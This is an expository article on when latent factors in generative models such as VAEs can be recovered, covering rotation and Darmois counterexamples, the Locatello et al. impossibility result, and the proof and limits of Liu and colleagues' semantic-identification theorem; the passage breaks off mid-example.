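# Identifiability of semantic and variation factors in latent-variable generative models

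## What does it mean to recover a latent factor, and why is data alone not enough?

A latent-variable generative model is a statistical model in which hidden quantities, called latent variables or factors, produce the observed data. Statisticians have long used such models under the name of factor analysis. The variational autoencoder (VAE), a neural network that compresses each observation into a few numbers and rebuilds the observation from them, is a modern descendant. Besides a good fit, users of these models often want the latent variables to correspond to something meaningful, such as the identity of an object, the source of a signal, or the cause of a measurement. Identifiability theory is the branch of statistics that studies when this is possible from the data.

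In many applications the factors fall into two groups, semantic and variation. In a collection of photographs of desks and beds, shot in workspaces and bedrooms, the semantic factor s describes the shape of the furniture, which determines what the photograph means. The variation factor v describes the room, which changes the picture but not its meaning. Much of the literature calls the two groups content (c) and style (s) instead. A labelling function g assigns each photograph its label, y = g(s), which is "desk" or "bed". A model that has recovered s gives the same desk the same value in every room.

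The model itself has three parts:

(s, v) ~ p(s, v),  x = f(s, v) + noise.

The *prior* p(s, v) is the joint distribution of the hidden factors. These factors may be correlated, since most desks stand in workspaces and most beds in bedrooms. The *decoder* f, also called the mixing function, turns the factors into the observation x, here the photograph. The noise accounts for whatever the factors do not explain, such as grain from the camera sensor.

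Most of the theory ignores the noise. Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, give the conditions that justify this. The noise must have a fixed distribution, and two decoders must give the same noisy data exactly when they give the same noiseless data. The paper also requires the decoder to be injective, so two different combinations of furniture and room never give the same photograph. A close-up that leaves out the room violates this requirement, because changing the room would not change the photograph.

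### Identifiability and its grades

Suppose a researcher considers a set of candidate models, each a pair of a decoder and a prior. The set is identifiable if no two different candidates produce the same distribution of observations:

if (f₁, p₁) and (f₂, p₂) give the same distribution of x, then f₁ = f₂ and p₁ = p₂.

*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates the definition with a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, enough tosses determine it. But suppose the tosses come from a computer program that draws a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and prints "heads" when the number is zero or more. The probability of heads then depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so infinitely many pairs (μ, σ) fit any record of tosses equally well. More tosses or a better algorithm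 would not help, because identifiability is a property of the model, not of the estimation method.

Latent factors usually can't be recovered exactly. For example, nothing in a photograph fixes the units in which a model should measure the shape of a desk. Researchers therefore ask how much two equally good models can differ. Generating a photograph from the first model's factors and then inferring the second model's factors from that photograph gives a map from one set of factors to the other, A = f₂⁻¹ ∘ f₁. A model is identifiable *up to* a class of maps if every such A between two equally good models belongs to that class. A smaller class makes the result stronger.

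| Grade | How two equally good models may differ | Desks and beds |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | Single factors swap places, and each changes its own scale | One number follows shape alone and another follows the room alone, in unknown order and units |
| Block-identifiability | ŝ = h(s), with h invertible | The numbers in ŝ hold everything about shape and nothing about the room, perhaps in scrambled form |
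| Linear maps | (ŝ, v̂) = L(s, v) + c, with L an invertible matrix | Each number may blend shape and room in fixed proportions |
| No guarantee | Any map that leaves the data distribution unchanged | The numbers may follow anything |

Rescaling means multiplying by a constant in linear models and any one-to-one change of scale in nonlinear ones. Xi and Bloem-Reddy call a property stronger than all four grades strong identifiability, where each observation has exactly one possible set of factors. The order of the middle two rows depends on the purpose. A linear map preserves proportions that an arbitrary h can destroy, but it can also mix information about the room into ŝ, which is the damaging error in the desks and beds example.

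Block-identifiability is also called subspace identifiability. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, use the term for their goal of recovering the features of a text that reflect what human judges prefer, without mixing in features such as length. Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, apply it to the factors that carry information about a label. In their example, the label records whether a picture shows a horse. The horse's head is one of the factors that carry information about that label, and parts of the background are among the other factors.

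How much identifiability a model needs depends on its use. For predicting labels, block-identifiability is enough, because if ŝ = h(s) then y = g(h⁻¹(ŝ)), and a classifier can learn g ∘ h⁻¹ as readily as g. Editing requires more. Xi and Bloem-Reddy consider two laboratories that fit equally good models to the same data, then move one factor of a given observation by a fixed amount and generate the result. The two edited pictures agree in every case only if the map A between the models is a pure shift. A model that is good enough for classification can therefore still produce arbitrary results when used to edit a picture, for example to make a desk a little wider.

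### A rotation that no data can detect

The simplest failure needs two factors and some school algebra. Let s and v each be a single number. Positive s means desk-like, negative s bed-like; positive v means a room like a workspace, negative v a room like a bedroom. Suppose both are independent and standard normal, that is, bell-shaped with mean 0 and variance 1. Now turn the pair by 45 degrees:

s′ = (s + v)/√2,  v′ = (v − s)/√2.

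The prior density is p(s, v) = (1/2π) exp(−(s² + v²)/2), which depends on the factors only through s² + v². Expanding the squares shows that s′² + v′² = s² + v², and a rotation does not stretch areas. The new factors therefore have exactly the same density as the old ones and are again independent standard normals. Next, define a new decoder that undoes the rotation before it draws the picture:

f′(s′, v′) = f((s′ − v′)/√2, (s′ + v′)/√2).

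Every photograph comes out exactly as before, so the models (f, p) and (f′, p) give the same distribution of photographs. We therefore cannot tell the two models apart, however many photographs we have.

Yet the new factors are very different from s and v. The factor s′ has a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with both s and v, while v′ has a correlation of 0.71 with v and −0.71 with s. A typical desk in a workspace, with s = 1 and v = 1, gets s′ = 1.41, and a typical bed in a bedroom, with s = −1 and v = −1, gets s′ = −1.41. So s′ separates desks from beds when each is in its usual room, but a desk in a bedroom and a bed in a workspace both get s′ = 0, and s′ alone can't distinguish them.

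Rotating by any other angle works as well, so there are infinitely many rival models. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) gives the general version, which rotates two of many factors by an arbitrary angle and leaves the others unchanged. Correlation between shape and room does not help identify them if the prior is still normal, because we can make the factors independent with a linear map, rotate them, and restore the correlation with the inverse map.

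For linear decoders, the trouble lies with the normal distribution. Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes x = Az, where A is an invertible matrix and the entries of z are independent, with at most one of them normal. Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof that this determines the factors up to order and scale. Once the data are standardised, it remains only to find which rotations keep the factors independent. Independence means that the logarithm of the density is a sum of one-variable functions, so its mixed second derivatives are zero. Written as a matrix equation, this condition requires the rotation to turn one diagonal matrix into another, where the diagonal entries of the first are the second derivatives of the factors' log-densities. For normal factors those derivatives are constant and equal, so the matrix is a multiple of the identity and every rotation satisfies the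 equation. For other distributions the derivatives vary from point to point. At some point they all differ, and then only a reordering of the axes, with possible changes of sign, satisfies the equation.

### Darmois's construction

Photographs depend nonlinearly on the furniture and rooms they show. If the decoder can be any nonlinear function, non-normal factors are no longer enough to make the model identifiable, for a reason that the mathematician Georges Darmois found in 1952.

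Take two observed numbers, x₁ and x₂, that may depend on each other in any way. Build two new numbers:

u₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁),  u₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

The first factor, u₁, is the percentile rank of x₁ among all observations. The second, u₂, is the percentile rank of x₂ among only the observations that share the same x₁. Within every such group, u₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so knowing x₁ gives no information about u₂, and u₁ and u₂ are independent. The construction is reversible, so u₁ and u₂ are valid hidden factors, and its inverse is a valid decoder that reproduces the data exactly. With more observed variables, each new rank is taken among the observations that share the same values of all the earlier variables. As *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) sets out, the result is a set of independent variables, uniform on the unit cube, whose matrix of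 derivatives is triangular because the first factor depends only on the first observed variable, the second on the first two, and so on.

The first of these "factors" is just x₁ on another scale. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out that if independence were the only criterion, any observed variable could count as a hidden component, which is absurd. Hyvärinen and colleagues also note that an analyst can replace x₁ with almost any function of x₁ and x₂ before running the construction, so almost any function of the data could count as a recovered factor. In the furniture example, the brightness of a patch of wall would qualify.

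Assumptions about the shape of the factors' distributions do not solve this problem. Since u₁ and u₂ are uniform, a further transformation can give each of them any distribution, including those of the true s and v. The false factors then match the true ones in every statistic that depends only on the factors.

*Nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1999) turned the construction into a general negative result. If the set of decoders is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions, and the paper shows how to generate parametrised families of them. An earlier conference version, *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998), contrasted this with the linear case, where only trivial ambiguities of order and scale remain.

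The argument assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Time series violate this assumption, and so do data that come with an auxiliary variable. An auxiliary variable is an observed quantity that shifts the prior, such as the time or source of each photograph.

### Locatello and colleagues on disentanglement

These results had little influence on the first wave of deep generative models. From about 2016, machine-learning researchers built many VAE variants meant to learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images alone. In a disentangled representation, each learned number follows one underlying factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) responded to this work with a theorem and a very large experiment in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*.

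Their theorem concerns any prior with two or more independent factors that has a density. For every such prior there are infinitely many invertible maps of the factors that leave their joint distribution unchanged, while every new factor depends on every old one almost everywhere. The proof carries the rotation above over to other distributions:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile rank, which makes it uniform.
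2. Convert each uniform variable to a standard normal one.
3. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

For step 3 they use the matrix I − 2wwᵀ, where w is a vector of length 1, and varying w continuously gives the infinite family. With uniform factors and the 45-degree rotation in step 3, a photograph with s = 0.9 and v = 0.9 gets s′ ≈ 0.96. Changing only the room, to v = 0.1, lowers s′ to 0.5.

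The original and rotated models produce identical data, so a method that uses only x cannot be right for both. If its representation is disentangled with respect to one, it is entangled with respect to the other. The theorem of Locatello and colleagues covers arbitrary generative models with independent factors, though they expected a similar result for dependent ones. A method may still succeed on real data whose structure happens to suit it, but the theorem rules out success without assumptions, which they call inductive biases, about both the model and the data.

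The team looked for signs of such luck by training more than 12,000 models on seven data sets of simple images. They used six VAE variants, each with six strengths of its extra penalty and 50 random seeds, and scored every model on six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Models with a poor setting often outscored models with a good one because they had a better seed.

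There was also no way to pick out the good models without labels, because reconstruction error and the other quantities available without supervision had no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings chosen with labels on one data set did at least as well as randomly chosen settings on a new data set in 59.3% of trials when the disentanglement measure stayed the same, and in 54.9%, which is close to chance, when the measure changed too.

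The variation between seeds fits the theorem, since training runs with many equally good solutions available should land on different ones, but ordinary optimisation noise would also make runs differ. The study has other weaknesses. Its extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the disentanglement measures do not always agree, and the models were small and trained on toy images. The theorem does not depend on network size, however, and research since then has mostly looked for extra assumptions. Both 2025 papers by Ng and colleagues start from the impossibility results and add information, such as several data sources or the judgements of several people.

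### Decoders and priors fix the ambiguity that remains

The failures and the one success so far look like separate tricks. Xi and Bloem-Reddy showed that a single rule covers them. For a set of allowed decoders F and a set of allowed priors P, define two collections of maps on the hidden factors:

- A(F) contains every map f₂⁻¹ ∘ f₁ that arises from two allowed decoders.
- A(P) contains every map that carries one allowed prior to another, or to itself.

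They prove that the model's ambiguity is exactly A(F) ∩ A(P). Two models with the same data distribution are linked by the map f₂⁻¹ ∘ f₁, which must carry the first prior to the second. Conversely, any map of this form that carries one prior to another gives a pair of models that cannot be distinguished with any amount of data.

Factor analysis allows linear decoders and one fixed prior, the standard normal. The intersection then contains the linear maps that preserve the standard normal, which are rotations and reflections. It excludes rescaling, which would change the prior. Linear ICA allows the same decoders and every independent non-normal prior. The intersection now includes rescaling, since it turns one allowed prior into another, and excludes rotations. Nonlinear ICA with unrestricted decoders puts no limit on A(F), so the intersection contains everything in A(P), including the rotations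 of Locatello and colleagues and the maps that Darmois's construction supplies. Fixing the prior in advance does not solve this, because almost any single prior has non-trivial maps that preserve it, and finding a prior without them is very hard.

Restricting the decoder can rule out spurious solutions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) scores decoders in a way that, under suitable assumptions, distinguishes the true model from Darmois solutions and rotated ones. Xi and Bloem-Reddy go further and allow only triangular increasing decoders, in which the first observed variable depends only on the first factor, the second on the first two factors, and so on. These decoders can still turn any distribution with a positive density into any other. With a fixed prior, they are also strongly identifiable, because the only triangular increasing map that carries a distribution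 to itself is the identity.

The unique triangular solution is made of the same conditional percentile ranks as Darmois's. If the true decoder is triangular, the model recovers the true factors. If it is not, the model still fits the data perfectly and gives a single answer, but that answer is wrong, since its first factor is just the percentile rank of the first observed variable. Identifiability ensures that models in the candidate set that fit the data agree on the factors. Those factors are the real s only when the real decoder and prior are in the set, which the observations alone usually cannot confirm.

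Xi and Bloem-Reddy's theorem also gives an exact form to the goal for desks and beds. Full uniqueness is unnecessary. It is enough that every map left in the intersection has the form

A(s, v) = (h(s), k(s, v)),

so that the new semantic factor ignores the room, while the new variation factor may depend on both. The 45-degree rotation violates this, since s′ changes by 0.71 for every unit of v. Labels can remove such maps, because no function of s′ alone reproduces y = g(s). Further environments, each a data source with its own prior and the same decoder, can remove them too, because a map then has to be compatible with every one of the priors at once.

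## How can labels single out the semantic factor in one training domain?

Labels add information that photographs lack, because a person who labels a photograph "desk" or "bed" responds to the furniture and ignores the room. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020) used this difference in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* to prove that, under certain conditions, a model that fits the photographs and labels of a single training domain recovers the semantic factor s, even if s correlates with the variation factor v in that domain. Other causal methods often need data from several environments or from experiments.

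### The Causal Semantic Generative model

In Liu and colleagues' Causal Semantic Generative model (CSG), the joint distribution over factors, photographs and labels is the product of three terms.

The prior p(s, v) allows any correlation between furniture and room. The distribution p(x | s, v) describes how the two factors produce a photograph, and p(y | s) describes how the furniture produces a label. The model's diagram has arrows from s to x, v to x and s to y, and an undirected line between s and v.

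Liu and colleagues decide where the causal arrows go by asking what would happen if someone changed each variable from outside. One variable causes another if changing the first may change the second, but not the reverse. Their example is a photographer who takes a picture of a scene and labels it.

- **Between x and y there is no arrow.** A broken camera sensor changes the picture but not the photographer's label. Distracting the photographer may spoil the label but leaves the picture alone. Any link between the two must come from hidden factors that affect both.
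- **Arrows run from the hidden factors to x and y.** A different piece of furniture gives a different picture and perhaps a different label, whereas a broken sensor or a wrong label does nothing to the furniture.
- **No arrow runs from v to y.** A new background changes the picture but not the label.
- **The line between s and v has no direction.** Desks tend to stand in workspaces, but moving a desk into a bedroom turns neither the bedroom into a workspace nor the desk into a bed.

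The model needs v even though v does not affect the label. If s were the only hidden variable, it would also have to account for the room, and the correlation between furniture and room would hide the mistake.

Researchers disagree about the direction of the arrow between s and y. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) uses both directions, for different kinds of data. Someone drawing a digit chooses which one to draw beforehand, so the label comes before the shape, whereas someone labeling an existing image judges its features, so the shape comes before the label. Liu and colleagues reject the arrow from y to s because y is a recorded label that may contain errors, and adding errors to the labels does not change the labeled objects. Their objection is sound for recorded labels, but it does not apply to the intention behind a drawing.

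The missing arrow from x to y is harder to defend, since many annotators see only the photograph. Liu and colleagues reply that people perceive the shape directly and label what they perceive. That is plausible for clear pictures, but in a dark or grainy one the noise can influence the label, which violates the model's assumption. An annotator who calls every small table in a bedroom a bedside table also breaks the rule about v, because the room then influences the label. The room therefore belongs to s, which stands for whatever determines the label. If the labels were "workspace" and "bedroom", the room would be s and the furniture v in the same photographs.

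### Semantic-identification

Suppose the true model has decoder f, labelling function g and prior p, and a learned model has f′, g′ and p′. Liu and colleagues call the learned model *semantic-identified* if there is a map Φ, invertible and continuous in both directions, that takes the true factors to the learned ones and meets two requirements:

1. Φ carries the true prior to the learned prior, and matching factors give the same distribution of photographs and labels in both models.
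2. The semantic part of Φ(s, v) does not depend on v, so Φ(s, v) = (h(s), k(s, v)).

Under the assumptions of their theorem h is also invertible, which makes this block-identifiability of s.

Disentanglement also requires that the learned variation factor not depend on the true s, whereas semantic-identification lets it depend on both true factors. For example, suppose positive s means a desk and negative s a bed, while positive v means a workspace and negative v a bedroom. A model that learns s′ = s and v′ = v + s is semantic-identified but not disentangled. If a user holds v′ at 0 and moves s′ from −1 to 1, the true v moves from 1 to −1, so the picture changes from a bed in a workspace to a desk in a bedroom.

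Semantic-identification is also different from statistical independence of the learned factors. The 45-degree rotation of two normal factors kept them independent but mixed the room into the semantic factor. And if desks are mostly found in workspaces, the correct factors are dependent.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Theorem 5 of Liu and colleagues states that a learned CSG is semantic-identified under the following assumptions.

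- **Additive noise.** Each photograph is x = f(s, v) + μ, where the noise μ is independent of the factors. A numerical label is y = g(s) + ν, with independent noise ν. For a label that is a category, g(s) is the list of class probabilities. Both f and g have bounded derivatives up to the third order.
- **Bijective f.** Every noiseless photograph comes from exactly one combination of s and v. Since photographs have far more pixels than factors, Liu and colleagues treat the space of photographs as the lower-dimensional surface that real pictures occupy.
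- **Injective g.** Two different semantic values never have the same g(s).
- **Bounded prior.** The logarithms of the true and the learned prior densities stay within finite limits, as do their first and second derivatives. This excludes a domain where every desk stands in a workspace and every bed in a bedroom.
- **Suitable noise.** Either the variance of μ shrinks to zero, or the characteristic function of μ is non-zero almost everywhere.
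- **Perfect fit.** The learned model gives exactly the true distribution p(x, y), which presupposes unlimited data.

The additive noise assumption excludes some popular generators, including generative adversarial networks and flow-based models. The bijectivity and injectivity assumptions exclude dummy dimensions, which f and g would ignore and another model could fill with anything. The theorem also assumes that the model's s and v have the same numbers of dimensions as the true ones, so whoever builds the model must choose those numbers correctly.

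The characteristic function of μ is the average of exp(i t·μ), the Fourier transform of its density. It measures how much of each frequency t remains after noise blurs a distribution. For one-dimensional normal noise with variance σ², it equals exp(−σ²t²/2), which is never zero. Uniform noise also meets the condition, because its characteristic function is zero only at isolated frequencies. The density (1 − cos μ)/(πμ²) does not, because its characteristic function is zero at every frequency above 1. This noise erases all fine detail in the distribution of photographs, and more data cannot recover it.

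### The proof by deconvolution

The proof for noise with a non-zero characteristic function takes four short steps. It starts from two models that give the same p(x, y) and defines

Φ = f′⁻¹ ∘ f,

which draws a noiseless photograph with the true decoder and reads off its factors with the learned one. Write w = f(s, v) for a noiseless photograph, r(w) for its density under the true model, and G(w) for the value of g(s) that belongs to the furniture in it. Let r′ and G′ be the same quantities under the learned model.

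1. **Deconvolve p(x).** Adding independent noise blurs the density of noiseless photographs:

   p(x) = ∫ r(w) p_μ(x − w) dw.

The Fourier transform turns this blurring into multiplication by the characteristic function of the noise, so dividing by that function undoes it. Both models have the same p(x) and the same noise, so r = r′, and Φ maps the true prior to the learned one.

2. **Deconvolve p(x)E[y|x].** Given s, the label depends on neither the room nor the pixel noise, so the expected label of a photograph with noiseless version w is G(w). Therefore

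   p(x)E[y|x] = ∫ G(w) r(w) p_μ(x − w) dw.

   The same division gives G(w) r(w) = G′(w) r′(w).

3. **Divide.** Since r = r′, it follows that G = G′ wherever r is positive. The bounded prior makes r positive for every combination of furniture and room.

4. **Use injectivity.** Put w = f(s, v) into G = G′:

   g(s) = g′(Φ_S(s, v)) for all s and v,

   where Φ_S is the semantic part of Φ. Changing v leaves the left side alone. Since g′ never takes the same value twice, Φ_S(s, v) cannot change either, so it is a function h(s) of the furniture alone. If two pieces of furniture had the same h(s), they would also have the same g(s), which the injectivity of g forbids. So h is invertible.

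The first step uses only photographs and, like the theory without labels, yields a map that carries one allowed prior to another. The labels then rule out every such map that mixes the room into s.

This version of the proof uses the bounded prior only to ensure that r is positive. The bounds on the derivatives matter when the noise instead shrinks to zero, because Liu and colleagues then approximate the blurred quantities and need the approximation errors to vanish.

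### A rival model with some of the room in s

A small example shows how the labels do their work. Let s and v be single numbers and let g(s) = 2s, so that the label is a numerical score y = 2s + ν. A rival model has the semantic variable s′ = s + αv, where α measures how much of the room has leaked in, and it keeps v′ = v. It uses the decoder

f′(s′, v′) = f(s′ − αv′, v′)

and the prior p′(s′, v′) = p(s′ − αv′, v′). Every photograph comes out as before, whatever α is, so photographs alone cannot exclude the rival.

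To match the labels too, the rival needs a function g′ with g′(s + αv) = 2s for every s and v. A photograph with s = α and v = 0 has s′ = α, and so does one with s = 0 and v = 1. The first requires g′(α) = 2α and the second requires g′(α) = 0, so α must be 0.

The argument needs both photographs to be possible, so the prior must give positive density to every combination of s and v. A rival that uses s + αv with α ≠ 0 cannot predict 2s exactly. If s and v are independent standard normals, its best prediction has error variance 4α²/(1 + α²). At α = 1 this is 2, half the variance of 2s. At α = 0.1 it is about 0.04, which is small compared with label noise of variance 1. The theorem excludes both rivals because it assumes unlimited data, but a small training set may not be enough to distinguish α = 0.1 from α = 0.

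### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

The impossibility theorem that Locatello and colleagues proved for unlabelled data can still apply when labels are added. One could treat the pair (x, y) as a single larger observation, with a decoder from (s, v) to both parts, and the theorem would apply to that observation.

Labels can single out s because the CSG has no arrow from v to y. The rival in the example above could have reproduced every label by computing y = 2(s′ − αv′) + ν, but the CSG does not let the label depend on v′. The 45-degree rotation is ruled out for the same reason. Its factors satisfy s = (s′ − v′)/√2, so a score of 2s becomes √2(s′ − v′), which depends on both rotated factors. Liu and colleagues note that removing the arrow breaks the symmetry between s and v, whereas the impossibility theorem allows any factor to influence any part of the data.

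Theorem 5 also proves less, since it recovers s only as a whole and does not separate the numbers inside it. If s consists of the width and height of the furniture, a learned model may still mix the two. The maps of Locatello and colleagues can therefore still mix the numbers within s, and likewise those within v.

### The noise distribution must be known

The first two steps of the proof divide by the characteristic function of the noise, so the conclusions r = r′ and Gr = G′r′ follow only if that function is the same in both models. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote to the proof, where they require that the two models share the noise distribution or that the learner know the true one.

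The requirement has real consequences. Suppose that a "photograph" consists of two measurements, x₁ = s + μ₁ and x₂ = v + μ₂, each with normal noise of variance 0.5. Let s and v be normal with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and let y = 2s + ν with normal ν. (A normal log-density is unbounded, but the deconvolution proof needs only a positive prior, so the example is fair.) A rival assumes that the measurement noise has variance 0.25. It makes up the difference by giving its noiseless measurements w₁ and w₂ a variance of 1.25 each, and it keeps their covariance at 0.5. To reproduce the link between measurements and labels, it then has to predict

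y ≈ 1.52 w₁ + 0.19 w₂,

with some extra label noise. All variances and covariances of x₁, x₂ and y agree with the true model, and since everything is normal, the two models have the same distribution of data. But the rival's semantic variable is proportional to w₁ + 0.125 w₂, which is s + 0.125v in terms of the true factors. The room has leaked in.

The leak comes from the noise in x₁. When the measurement of the furniture is noisy, the room helps to predict the label, because rooms correlate with furniture. In a model with the right noise level, this correlation accounts for the room's predictive value. A model with too little noise can fit the data only if the room has its own effect on the label.

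Liu and colleagues reply that the noise distribution is easier to specify than the decoder, and that the decoder dominates when noise is small. The example supports the second point, since even a rival that assumes no noise has a leak of only about 0.007 if the true noise variance is 0.01 instead of 0.5. In their own experiments, they set the noise level by hand. For handwritten digits they used a standard deviation of 0.03, chosen to be small to suit the theory. For one set of photographs they used a variance of 0.1, picked from a grid running from 0.0001 to 30,000. So the guarantee is strongest for clean images, where a wrong guess about the noise matters least.

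### The number of classes limits the size of s

For categorical labels, the most restrictive assumption is that g is injective. With K classes, g(s) is a list of K probabilities that add up to 1, so only K − 1 of them are free. By invariance of domain, a continuous function cannot map a region of higher dimension into a space of K − 1 dimensions without sending two points to the same place. So if g is continuous and injective, s can have at most K − 1 dimensions. With the two labels "desk" and "bed", s can only be a single number.

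The models that Liu and colleagues trained are far above this limit.

| Data set | Classes | Most dimensions of s that an injective g allows | Dimensions of s in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted-MNIST (handwritten 0s and 1s, moved sideways) | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| ImageCLEF-DA (photographs from three collections) | 12 | 11 | 256 |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) | 7 | 6 | 512 |
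| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 5 | 4 | 512 |

So g cannot be injective in any of these models, and Theorem 5 does not apply to their s as a whole. The first three steps of the proof do not use injectivity, so G = G′ still holds, and the learned model assigns the right class probabilities to every noiseless photograph. Only the fourth step fails. Suppose that s consists of the height and colour of the furniture and that the class probabilities depend on height alone. A rival model can then add any amount of v to its colour variable and still match every photograph and label. The labels prevent such mixing only for height.

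This does not hurt prediction of the same labels, because a classifier needs only the class probabilities. But it matters to anyone who wants to reuse s for another task, such as predicting whether a desk has drawers.

Injectivity also requires the class probabilities to change with every change in s. If all annotators call every desk "desk" and every bed "bed", then g(s) is (1, 0) for all desks and (0, 1) for all beds, so the labels reveal only the class of the furniture. A continuous shape is recoverable only if annotators become gradually less sure as the shape changes, for instance as a desk becomes lower and wider until some of them call it a bed. Clean labels, which practitioners usually prefer, are therefore less informative for this purpose than uncertain ones. A numerical score such as y = 2s + ν avoids the problem when s is a single number, but if s consists of several numbers,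 at least as many scores are needed.

Zhou and Klindt reached a similar limit by assuming that the logarithms of the class probabilities are, up to a shared constant, linear functions of the hidden factors, with a weight matrix W. The rank of W, which is at most K − 1, is the number of directions in factor space that influence the labels. They prove that a classifier with at least that many internal dimensions, trained to its optimum, represents those directions up to a linear map. Its other dimensions may contain anything, because they do not affect the training loss. Labels identify the same part of s in the CSG, except that Liu and colleagues allow any injective g and so recover s only up to an arbitrary invertible h.

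Zhou and Klindt also tested classifiers with too few dimensions. They fixed the rank at 8 and trained encoders with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 dimensions on three distributions of the factors. Below 8 dimensions, nonlinear encoders fitted the class probabilities better than linear ones. At 8 and above, both kinds reached an error near zero. A representation with too few dimensions therefore distorts the factors. The models in the table above have too many, which leaves room for unprotected content.

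Reversing the arrow between label and factors does not remove the limit. In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) assume that each class has a centre on a sphere and that the factors of its members scatter evenly around that centre. They prove that ordinary classification training then recovers all the factors up to a linear map, provided the class centres are numerous and well spread out. In Zhou and Klindt's version with the same arrow direction, there must be more classes than factors, which is again the K − 1 limit. Recovery up to a linear map also differs from semantic-identification, because the map can combine shape and room in any proportions, so a classifier can satisfy the theorem without separating s from v.

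Theorems that treat the class as an auxiliary variable require still more classes. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) reports that a standard strategy needs 2n + 1 classes or domains for n factors. Ten semantic dimensions would therefore need 21 classes, compared with the 11 that an injective g requires. In the slides for their paper, Liu and colleagues give this need for many values as the reason labels are unsuitable as an auxiliary variable. When the labels are categories, their own theorem also requires a minimum number of classes, though a smaller one.

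Zhou and Klindt show that if only a few factors are active in each observation, the labels may determine more factors than the K − 1 dimensions would suggest. The method is compressed sensing, which reconstructs a long list of mostly zero numbers from a few weighted sums of them. If at most k factors are active at once, the weighted sums that determine the labels must not all be zero for any non-zero list with 2k or fewer active entries. Otherwise, two different sets of factor values could give the same sums. A factor that influences no class violates this condition, because every sum is zero when it alone is active. Sparsity can therefore let labels determine a larger semantic factor, but not the variation factor v.

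## What does the bounded-prior condition require?

The labels could rule out the rival with s′ = s + αv only because the training domain contained two photographs with the same s′ and different scores. Liu and colleagues make sure that such photographs exist with the bounded-prior condition, which applies to both the true and the learned model. There must be finite numbers B₀, B₁ and B₂ such that, for every s and v,

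|log p(s, v)| ≤ B₀,  |∇ log p(s, v)| ≤ B₁,  ‖∇² log p(s, v)‖ ≤ B₂,

where ∇ is the vector of first derivatives (the slope) and ∇² the matrix of second derivatives. The bound on log p has a lower and an upper side with different effects, so the condition has four parts.

| Part | What it excludes | Use in the deconvolution proof | Use in the vanishing-noise proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| log p ≥ −B₀ | Combinations of furniture and room that never occur | Permits division by r, though any positive density would do | Permits division by p(x) |
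| log p ≤ B₀ | Density that piles up without limit on a curve | None | Limits the error in p(x) |
| Slope of log p ≤ B₁ | Sudden drops in density | None | Limits the errors in p(x) and in the expected label |
| Second derivatives ≤ B₂ | Sharp ridges in the density | None | Limits the error in p(x) |

### Full support and the division step

The deconvolution proof shows that r = r′ and Gr = G′r′, where r is the density of noiseless photographs and G gives each one's score. We can cancel r to get G = G′ only where r is positive. At the photograph f(s, v), r equals p(s, v) times a positive factor for how much the decoder locally stretches or squeezes space, so r is positive wherever the prior is. This part of the proof therefore requires only that the prior be positive for every combination of s and v, a condition called *full support*.

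Small gaps in the domain can still leave s identifiable. For example, the domain could lack only the photographs with v exactly equal to s. Deconvolution gives the equalities for almost every photograph, and because G and G′ are continuous, they also agree on the rest.

The upper bound is unnecessary here. Suppose that 99% of photographs follow v = s exactly and the other 1% are spread evenly over all combinations. The density is infinite on the line v = s, which violates the condition. But the 1% gives every combination a positive density, and the Fourier argument also works for distributions that put some of their probability on a line. So G = G′ everywhere, and s is still identifiable.

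### Liu and colleagues' reading of the condition

Liu and colleagues read the condition as ruling out deterministic links between s and v. Such a link would put all the probability on a lower-dimensional set, like the line v = s, where the density is infinite. The rival s + αv illustrates their intuition that if v varies for a given s, a semantic factor containing some of v predicts the label worse.

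Their example of an extreme case is a domain where all desks are in workspaces and all beds are in bedrooms, so no one can tell whether y labels the object or the background. This example does not quite match the reading. Because workspaces differ from one another, as do bedrooms, the prior fills two separate blocks, desks with workspaces and beds with bedrooms, and its density can be finite in both. The prior violates the lower bound, since a desk in a bedroom has density zero, but it need not violate the upper bound.

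What a model can learn from two such blocks depends on the labels. If y only distinguishes "desk" from "bed", a rival model that uses only the room reproduces every label. If y is the score 2s + ν, the same rival fails, because scores vary with shape inside each block and the room does not determine the shape. The ambiguity in the extreme case comes from coarse labels together with missing combinations.

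### A domain where rooms stay close to the usual

Let s and v be real numbers. In the training domain, s is uniform between 0 and 1, and given s, v is uniform between s − 0.1 and s + 0.1. The prior density is then 5 inside a narrow band around the line v = s and 0 outside it, so log p is −∞ outside the band and the condition fails.

The deconvolution proof still works inside the band. There r is positive, so G = G′, and therefore

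g(s) = g′(Φ_S(s, v)) whenever |v − s| < 0.1.

Since g′ is injective, Φ_S(s, v) takes the same value h(s) for all rooms within 0.1 of s. Outside the band the proof gives no information, and a rival can do what it likes there. One rival uses s′ = s inside the band, and outside it moves s′ towards v by half the distance by which v exceeds the band:

s′ = s + ½(v − s − 0.1) if v > s + 0.1,

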